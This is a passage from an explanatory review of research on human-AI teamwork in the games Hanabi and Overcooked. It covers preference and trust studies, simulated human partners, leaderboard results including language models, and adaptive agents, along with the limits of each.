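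Scores varied widely between individuals. Of the five participants with the largest differences between their two totals, four did better with the Other-Play agent. The fifth, who had the largest difference, scored 57 points more with SmartBot, an average of 19 points per game. Some of this variation was probably luck. Siu and colleagues let the order of the cards vary freely so that the games would cover a wide range of situations, but some shuffles make a perfect score impossible. Hu and colleagues had given both of their agents the same decks, which makes comparing their scores fairer.

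The study also tested only one agent of each kind. SmartBot is hand-written and the Other-Play agent is trained, but they differ in many other ways too. Rule-based agents differ among themselves, as Outer and Full did in the games that Fukushima and colleagues analysed. A different pair of agents might have produced the opposite preference.

Three games give two partners little time to get used to each other. Human players often agree on conventions before a game and discuss their mistakes afterwards, but participants could do neither with these agents. The Other-Play agent had been trained to cooperate with unfamiliar partners trained for the same purpose, which is not how people learn Hanabi. After 30 games, people might have learned to predict the agent, but they might also have grown more annoyed with it.

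Even so, the result is a problem for anyone who chooses agents by how well they play with other agents. The Other-Play agent had the best published record in such tests, and the researchers had expected people to like it. Allen told TechTalks that the findings might not apply to other games or kinds of work, where partners may depend on each other less closely than in Hanabi.

Like Hu and colleagues' test, the experiment included no games between two people, so it cannot show whether either mixed team was complementary. Eger, Martens and Alfaro Córdoba estimated in *An Intentional AI for Hanabi* (2017) that people score 15 to 20 points in a first game with an unfamiliar partner. If that is right, the average of 15.75 that people scored with an Other-Play agent in Hu and colleagues' test was near the bottom of that range.

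### Partners mistaken for people

An agent could be easier to work with if its hints followed the rules of ordinary conversation. Liang, Proft and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Communication of Actionable Information in Human-AI teams*, tested a rule-based agent based on the work of the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that listeners expect a speaker to be relevant and to say as much as is needed. If someone at dinner says "the salt is near you", the listener understands a request, because the remark would otherwise be pointless. Similarly, a Hanabi player can assume that her partner would not use a hint token on a card unless the hint was useful now.

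People averaged about 15 points with the agent in Liang and colleagues' experiment. According to a review by Siu and colleagues, the only significant survey result was that people were more likely to mistake this agent for a person. This suggests humanlike play, but it doesn't measure trust or preference, because people can mistake an agent for a human and still consider it a poor partner. Liang and colleagues recruited only from online gaming communities, so their participants probably knew more about games than most people.

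### One human partner and two agents

Siu and colleagues adapted most of their statements from earlier work on robots. In *More than Task Performance*, Attig, Wollstadt and colleagues (2024) set out to develop a questionnaire specifically for cooperation between people and AI, and tried an early version in a pilot study with Hanabi. The preliminary results suggested that people saw rule-based and learned agents differently.

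The full study, *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026), followed two years later. In it, 94 students each played two games with another person, two with a rule-based agent called Piers and two with a learned agent called Rainbow. They then answered two questionnaires about each partner on a scale from 1 to 6.

One set measures perceived cooperativity, or how capable and cooperative the partner seemed during the game. Its 14 statements come from a theory of joint activity in which a good partner, among other things, makes its intentions clear, behaves predictably and responds to direction. The other set measures teaming perception, the sense of having been a team. It separately covers the team as a whole, the partner's contribution and the participant's own.

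| Average rating (1 to 6) | Person | Rule-based agent | Learned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| The team as a whole | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| The partner's contribution | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| The participant's own contribution | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

The rule-based agent was rated fairly close to the human partner. The difference in perceived cooperativity was small, and the difference in overall teaming perception could be due to chance. The learned agent was rated more than one standard deviation below both on each scale.

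This study agrees with the earlier result and had three times as many participants, but it is weak evidence about learned agents in general. Rainbow is a very different agent from Other-Play. It had learned Hanabi by playing with Piers, and *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents* (Canaan, Gao and colleagues, 2020) found that most agents of this type play well only with partners they trained with. Attig and colleagues predicted that people would rate Rainbow lowest and used it to check whether their questions could detect a poor partner, which the study shows they can.

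Attig and colleagues report no game scores, so the published results do not show whether the students' teams played better with human or machine partners. Rainbow's low ratings may simply reflect bad results, since agents of this type tend to lose more games with unfamiliar partners. How cooperative people found a partner was also closely related to how competent they thought it was, with correlations from 0.67 for the learned agent to 0.84 for the human partner. The researchers recommend comparing the scales with scores and error rates in future work.

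After the games but before the questionnaire, the researchers told participants whether their partner had been a person or a machine. This could not have affected how people played, but it could have affected their ratings. People may forgive a strange hint if they have just learned that their partner was human, which could explain the human partner's small advantage over Piers. The disclosure cannot explain the large gap between the two agents, because participants knew that both were machines.

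The last row of the table shows another difficulty with questionnaires. Participants rated their own contribution about equally high whichever partner they had. Those who thought the learned agent less competent tended to rate themselves higher when playing with it. Attig and colleagues suggest that people generally see themselves as cooperative, and that Hanabi leaves players little choice but to cooperate. On either explanation, people's ratings of their own teamwork are weak evidence of how well the team worked.

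### Predicting preference without asking people

Reinforcement learning can take millions of games, too many for engineers to ask a person's opinion after each one. Allen told TechTalks that developers therefore need a substitute that a program can calculate and that tracks human preference. The score is the obvious candidate. If people simply like partners who help them win, training for a high score will also produce agents that people like.

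Siu and others tested this assumption in a 2025 study with 241 participants, which Attig and colleagues cite. They measured several properties of Hanabi agents without human players, then checked which ones predicted people's preferences. The final score of the human-AI team predicted these preferences less well than measures of how often an agent makes plainly inferior moves, how varied its actions are and how well it plays with other agents.

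People rated agents that made dominated moves more negatively. In game theory, a move is dominated if another available move is at least as good whatever the hidden facts are, and sometimes better. Suppose Ben knows from hints that his second card is a red 1, and the red stack has already reached 3. Playing the card would lose the team a life, while discarding it would lose nothing and get a hint token back. Discarding a card he knows he could play is a similar mistake.

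A partner can recognise such a mistake at once, without knowing the agent's strategy, which may be why it harms her opinion of the agent so much. She may be unable to tell a clever but unusual hint from a foolish one, but she can easily see that the red 1 was a bad play. In their first study, Siu and colleagues had already proposed adding a filter to stop a learned agent from making obvious mistakes, or a larger penalty for moves that break trust.

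The variety of an agent's actions is more abstract, and is commonly measured by entropy, which is highest when an agent uses all its options equally often. If an agent gives hints on half of its turns, plays a card on a quarter and discards on a quarter, the entropy is 1.5 bits. If it gives hints on 90% of its turns and divides the rest equally, the entropy is about 0.57 bits. Entropy describes an agent's habits but doesn't show whether any particular move was sensible.

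The third measure is cross-play. An agent that does well in it probably relies less on private codes, which may make it easier for a person to understand. But the Other-Play agent of 2021 was unpopular despite its excellent cross-play scores, so a high score does not guarantee that people will like an agent. The partners in those tests had mostly trained by the same method, so they varied much less than a group of people would.

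These measures predict preference, but an agent trained to improve them might do so without becoming a better partner. For example, it could avoid many obvious mistakes by playing a card only when certain that the card will fit. People might then find it safe but slow, and the deck could run out before the stacks were complete. Developers would have to test the retrained agent with people again.

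### Which result a designer needs

The score measures what the team achieved and, unlike trust and preference, can show complementarity. It matters most when somebody outside the team bears the consequences. A patient with cancer needs the radiologist and her program to find it, whether or not the radiologist enjoys working with the program. Three games are too few to estimate a team's score well, just as three scans would be too few to estimate how well the radiologist and her program detect cancer.

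Average trust ratings show what people expect of a partner, but not whether they rely on it appropriately. Researchers could check this by counting how often people act on hints that point to a playable card and how often they act on hints that do not. Siu and colleagues asked participants about trust but did not report a measure of reliance like this, so it is unclear whether distrust of the Other-Play agent lowered the team's score or prevented mistakes.

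Preference measures which partner a person would rather have. It matters most when people can refuse to use the system, or use it in name only and ignore what it does. MIT Lincoln Laboratory gives the example of an AI adviser for missile defence. Its users would be officers with decades of experience, and in the Hanabi study, self-described experts gave up on the learned agent more often than other players. If the officers did the same, the score the system could achieve with a willing partner would be of little use.

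Changing people's preference may not require changing how an agent plays. Allen suggested that participants might have trusted the learned agent if it could have explained its strange moves after the game, but his team had not tested this at the time. In the experiment with beer reviews, explanations made the AI more popular without improving the team's results, so a test of Allen's idea would have to record the score as well as the players' opinions.

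## Simulated human partners and the game Overcooked

Tests with people are slow and expensive, and nobody can repeat them exactly. Siu and colleagues' 174 Hanabi games were too few to tell whether one agent scored better than the other. An engineer who changes an agent every week would need new players every week, because the old ones would have learned from the earlier games. Many researchers therefore use human proxies, which are programs trained on records of human play. A proxy can play thousands of games overnight and will play the same way next year, but its scores are useful only if it plays enough like a person.

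Research groups used to build their own simulated human partners and keep them private, which made results hard to compare. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built a shared set for Hanabi that anyone can use to test an agent.

### How to build a human proxy

The researchers started with records of 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live. All the games follow the H-Group conventions, the site community's shared system.

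The first step was to train a neural network to imitate people by predicting a player's next move from everything that player had seen so far in the game. Imitation alone produces a fragile player. After one odd move, the imitator is in a situation that the records do not cover, so its next move is likely to be worse. When the two-player imitators played with copies of themselves, one lost all three lives in 11% of its games and the other in 18%. The three-player imitators lost about 70% of their games.

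The second step was reinforcement learning through self-play, with a penalty for straying from human play. Training minimises

(1 − λ) × reinforcement-learning loss + λ × KL(imitator, proxy),

where the first loss falls as the score rises and λ sets the weight of the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. For a single situation it is

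KL = Σ (imitator's probability of a move) × log(imitator's probability / proxy's probability),

summed over all the possible moves. Suppose the imitator would give a certain hint 70% of the time and play a card 30% of the time. If the proxy shifts to 50% and 50%, the divergence is only 0.08. If it almost abandons the hint and plays the card 99% of the time, the divergence is 2.62. The proxy can therefore correct human habits a little at low cost, but it pays heavily for giving up a move that people often make.

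Dizdarević and colleagues tested different weights on a smaller network. The table shows how often each version predicted the next move in human games it had not seen, and how it did in 5,000 games with copies of itself:

| λ | Human moves predicted | Perfect games | Games lost on lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.7% | 143 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 43.3% | 247 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 57.1% | 1,351 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 63.4% | 1,821 | 0 |
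| 0.70 | 66.8% | 1,166 | 113 |

The imitator predicted 67.4% of the moves. Without the penalty, the agent played safely with its copies but drifted far from human play. With a very large penalty, it kept some of the imitator's fragility. The final two-player proxies, which used penalty weights of 0.2 and 0.3, averaged 22.97 and 22.55 points with copies of themselves and lost at most one game in a thousand.

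### The thousand-game test

The proxies and most of the records stay private, so nobody can train an agent on the test partners. The researchers published 3,079 games for others to learn from, 1,858 of them for two players. Anyone who wants to test an agent registers in advance and gets a key for a single run of 1,000 games with the two-player proxies and 1,000 with the three-player proxies. The server shows the agent only what a player at the table would see. Failed games count as zero.

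These were the first results on the public leaderboard:

| Agent | Two players, mean | Two players, median | Three players, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 | not tested |
| Trained with an imitator as partner | 19.41 | 20 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 16 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 | 12.87 |
| Imitator improved with the penalty | 12.76 | 15 | 14.03 |
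| Self-play | 10.16 | 14 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, given the conventions | 9.91 | 0 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 0 | 14.38 |
| Imitator alone | 2.12 | 0 | 3.31 |
| *Proxies with each other* | *22.76* | *23* | *20.86* |

The imitators in this table learned only from the published games. Fictitious Co-Play, which trains an agent with a varied group of other agents, came from research on Overcooked.

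The best two-player agent, trained with Off-Belief Learning, used no human games. A few thousand records were evidently too few for the methods that relied on them. When Dizdarević and colleagues trained an agent with an imitator trained on all the records, it averaged 22.59 points, almost as many as the proxies score with each other. But the proxies came from the same records, so the score is weak evidence of how well the agent would play with people outside that dataset.

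DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, had no special training for Hanabi and chose its moves by reading a description of the game. It played 100 games instead of 1,000, so its averages are less precise. Its median score of zero in two-player games means it lost all its lives in at least half of them, even with a written explanation of the conventions.

### Newer language models

Language models have improved much since then, but researchers have mostly tested them at Hanabi with other programs as partners. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models in teams of two to five copies of the same model, with ten games for each team size. The best models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced human players. A program listed what each card could still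 be for these models. When four of the best models had to track the possibilities in their own notes instead, they scored 2.7 points lower on average.

Teams in this study kept their points after losing all their lives, so their scores look better than those on the leaderboard. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14.2 points with a copy of itself here and 5.43 with the proxies, but the scoring rule and the partner both changed, so it is unclear from these figures how much each contributed. The only mixed teams combined one Grok-3-mini with a group of weaker o4-mini models, and their average score was between those of the two unmixed teams.

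In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave much newer models two hours each to write a program that plays Hanabi. Each model was told to write a program that would cooperate with strangers, but it could test drafts only by having them play with copies of themselves. The finished program played without help from the model. In some runs, the model also received a description of the simplest H-Group conventions.

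The researchers tested the programs with copies, with programs from separate runs of the same model, with the challenge's proxies and with the Will-Hanabi bot, a program that members of the Hanabi community wrote to follow the H-Group conventions:

| Agent | Copies | Separate runs | Proxies | Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| GPT-6 Astra's programs | 19.69 | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
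| The same, given the conventions | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.1's programs | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| The same, given the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid based on GPT-6 Astra | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

With the written conventions, the programs played almost as well with the bot as the bot does with itself (21.05). They also used the finesse, an indirect hint that no level of Off-Belief Learning had picked up. The models had already learned something about these conventions. In a quiz, four of them earned 83% to 89% of the points for recalling the rules, but got only 42% to 75% of the worked examples right. This may be why their programs played better with the bot than Off-Belief Learning did, even without the written conventions.

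The hybrid is a neural network trained through self-play with an extra penalty for departing from the program's moves. Its design is similar to the proxies', except that a written program replaces the imitator. The hybrid scored best with both kinds of partner.

None of these partners was a person. Chirra and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence of safe or effective coordination with people in real settings.

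### Do the proxies play like people?

Dizdarević and colleagues found that their two-player proxies' first choice matched the human move 63% of the time in games the proxies had not seen, compared with 66% and 71% for the imitators they started from. The human move was among the proxies' four most likely choices 95% of the time, which is a good result because several moves are often reasonable. In three-player games, the first choice matched the human move only 43% or 44% of the time.

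The proxies also cooperated well with the imitators. One three-player imitator averaged 7.19 points with copies of itself but 18.92 with two proxies. An agent trained from the same starting point without the penalty gained much less from joining the proxies, reaching only 6.93. Proxies knew roughly as much as people did about the cards they played, and gave hints roughly as often. The researchers also went through one game by hand and judged that 58 of its 66 moves followed the conventions.

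These checks share a weakness, because they compare the proxies only with the records or with other programs trained on them. Predicting a human move in a game between two people does not test what a proxy does after an AI partner makes a move no person would make. The comparison of habits is weaker still, because two players can give hints equally often and mean different things by them. Dizdarević and colleagues write that the ultimate validation would be games between the proxies and people, which they left for future work.

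The Off-Belief Learning agent averaged 19.70 points with the proxies but 5.19 with the Will-Hanabi bot, although both partners are supposed to represent the H-Group community's conventions. The bot applies its rules strictly. The proxies learned from people who mix and adapt the rules, and later training may have made the proxies better at playing with an unusual partner. A human H-Group player could resemble either one, so a high score with the proxies does not guarantee a high score with people, even within this community.

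The proxies are an even less certain guide outside the hanab.live community. Fukushima and colleagues do not regard games on the site as a sample of casual play, and an agent that gives plain hints might do better with a beginner than you would expect from its score with the proxies.

Some of the recorded players may not be people. Fukushima and colleagues found that a known bot made at least one play in 457 of 1,055 recent completed games from the site. If bots were also common in the records used to train the proxies, the proxies partly imitate programs.

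The records also seem to leave out lost games, which score 0, since the lowest two-player score is 1. The average is 23.09, while the human pairs that Fukushima and colleagues studied on the same site averaged 18.5 with lost games included. The second training step removed most of the imitators' remaining failures, so the proxies are probably steadier partners than many of the people they represent.

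A proxy can respond to its partner during a game, because its network takes in everything that has happened so far, but it carries nothing over to the next game. A person who played many games with the same agent would learn its habits or perhaps work out a convention with it. Unlike a proxy, a person can also lose patience. Some of Siu and colleagues' participants gave up on the Other-Play agent after it ignored their hints. Tests with proxies may therefore underrate an agent that people can learn to understand and overrate one that annoys them.

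### Cooking together

Overcooked is a cooperative video game in which two cooks share a small kitchen. They carry onions to a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it, earning points as a team for each delivery. In the standard research version, both cooks see the whole kitchen, so they do not need a code to exchange hidden facts, but they have to divide the work and avoid blocking each other in narrow passages.

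Carroll and colleagues introduced this version of Overcooked in 2019, in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. They found that self-play agents cooperated poorly with people, and they trained other agents to play with a model that imitated human players. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse and colleagues (2021) instead used a method called Fictitious Co-Play. They trained several self-play agents, saved earlier, less skilled versions of each, and then trained a new agent to cooperate with all of them. Because these partners differ in habits and skill, the new agent cannot rely on one fixed routine.

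### Guessing the partner's strategy

A partner's strategy can also change during a game. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes an agent called TALENTS that tries to keep up. The researchers recorded games between many trained agents, sorted the styles of play into clusters, and trained TALENTS to respond to each one. During a game, it keeps a weight for every cluster and acts on the one with the highest weight. After each step, it multiplies the weight of a cluster by

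exp(−η × loss),

where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the cluster gave to the partner's actual move, and η sets how fast the agent learns. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and shares out a small part of the total equally.

Suppose there are two clusters, "carries onions" and "delivers soup", with equal weights. The partner walks towards the serving counter, which has a probability of 20% under the first cluster and 60% under the second. If η is 1, the new weights are 25% and 75%. If the agent then shares a tenth of the total weight equally between the clusters, they become 27.5% and 72.5%. This sharing keeps both weights from falling below 5%, so the agent can adapt quickly when an onion carrier starts delivering soup. In a test where the simulated partner changed halfway through the game, a version without sharing failed to detect the change and scored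 less in the second half.

The researchers recruited 119 people online. Each played three four-minute rounds in one of three kitchens, with two recipes and a time limit on orders. They played one round with TALENTS, one with an agent called GAMMA, and one with a simpler agent that had trained with a fixed group of partners. GAMMA had trained with a similar range of generated partners to TALENTS but did not sort them into types. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of the other agents. People also trusted TALENTS more and rated their teamwork with it as more fluent, but the paper reports these differences as significant only against the simpler agent.

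The researchers slowed the agents down to human speed, since people make only three or four moves in the time an agent makes ten. They excluded inactive players and people who failed attention checks. The published statistics imply that about 86 people remained in the analysis of scores and 64 in the analysis of ratings. No participant played with a version of TALENTS that could not adapt during the game, so the experiment does not show how much of its advantage came from adapting.

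### New partners in new kitchens

Most Overcooked agents train in the same kitchen where researchers later test them, but a household robot would have to work with strangers in homes it had never seen. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called CECP to work with unfamiliar partners in unfamiliar kitchens. They first trained partners by self-play in thousands of computer-generated kitchens and kept early, middle and late versions of each partner. CECP then learned to work with these partners in similarly varied kitchens. It also had to predict what the kitchen would look like after the next step, which requires anticipating its partner's move.

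In the main test, 73 people each played one short game with each of six agents, in random order. Half of the study took place in a ring-shaped kitchen and half in one with a long central counter. CECP had never trained in either kitchen, while four of its five rivals had trained in exactly those two. It still scored significantly higher with people than any of them did. People rated it more adaptive and less frustrating than the others, and said it got in their way less.

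CECP seems to adjust to its partner's skill. In one situation, a nearby pot needs two more onions and another pot needs only one. With a well-trained partner, CECP tends to use the nearby pot, since the partner will probably bring the last onion. With a poorly trained one, it more often walks to the other pot and completes a soup by itself. When people played, the skill level the researchers read from CECP's internal state loosely matched the experience the players reported.

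Zhang and colleagues also tested the agents with human proxies, and CECP again came first. This is some evidence that testing with proxies can identify the best agent, although these proxies were crude. Each simply imitated three to five recorded games per kitchen, whereas the Hanabi proxies were based on 101,096 games. A simple imitator may be good enough in Overcooked, where a strange move usually wastes a few seconds, while a misread hint in Hanabi can lose the team a life.

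### Which Hanabi findings recur

As in Hanabi, an agent's high score with copies of itself is a poor guide to how it does with strangers. This is clearest in Overcooked V2, a newer version whose kitchens require the cooks to signal to each other or agree on a routine during play. For one kitchen, Chirra and colleagues list an average of 172 points for self-play agents paired with their own copies and 36 for those paired with separately trained agents. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 200 and 196, respectively. GPT-6 Astra's programs also beat all the trained agents in such tests in all six kitchens, though the model could not name any of the kitchens when asked. These games, too, involved only AI partners.

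Training agents not to rely on private habits also helped them play with people in both games. Other-Play relabelled colours in Hanabi, and the Overcooked agents practised with varied partners. But a method that suits one game may not suit the other. Fictitious Co-Play became standard for Overcooked but averaged only 14 points with the human proxies in Hanabi.

In both Overcooked studies, the agent with the highest score also had better ratings, unlike in Hanabi, where Siu and colleagues found a split between score and opinion. One reason may be that an Overcooked player can see at once whether her partner is helping or standing in the way, whereas a Hanabi player may not learn until much later why her partner made an odd move. Another may be that the Overcooked studies compared trained agents only with each other, so they did not test whether people would prefer a simple, predictable program.

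Researchers could also use Overcooked to test complementarity directly. One player can manage alone in many of these kitchens, unlike in Hanabi, so researchers could compare a person alone, an agent alone and the two together in the same amount of time. Neither study had people cook alone or with another person.
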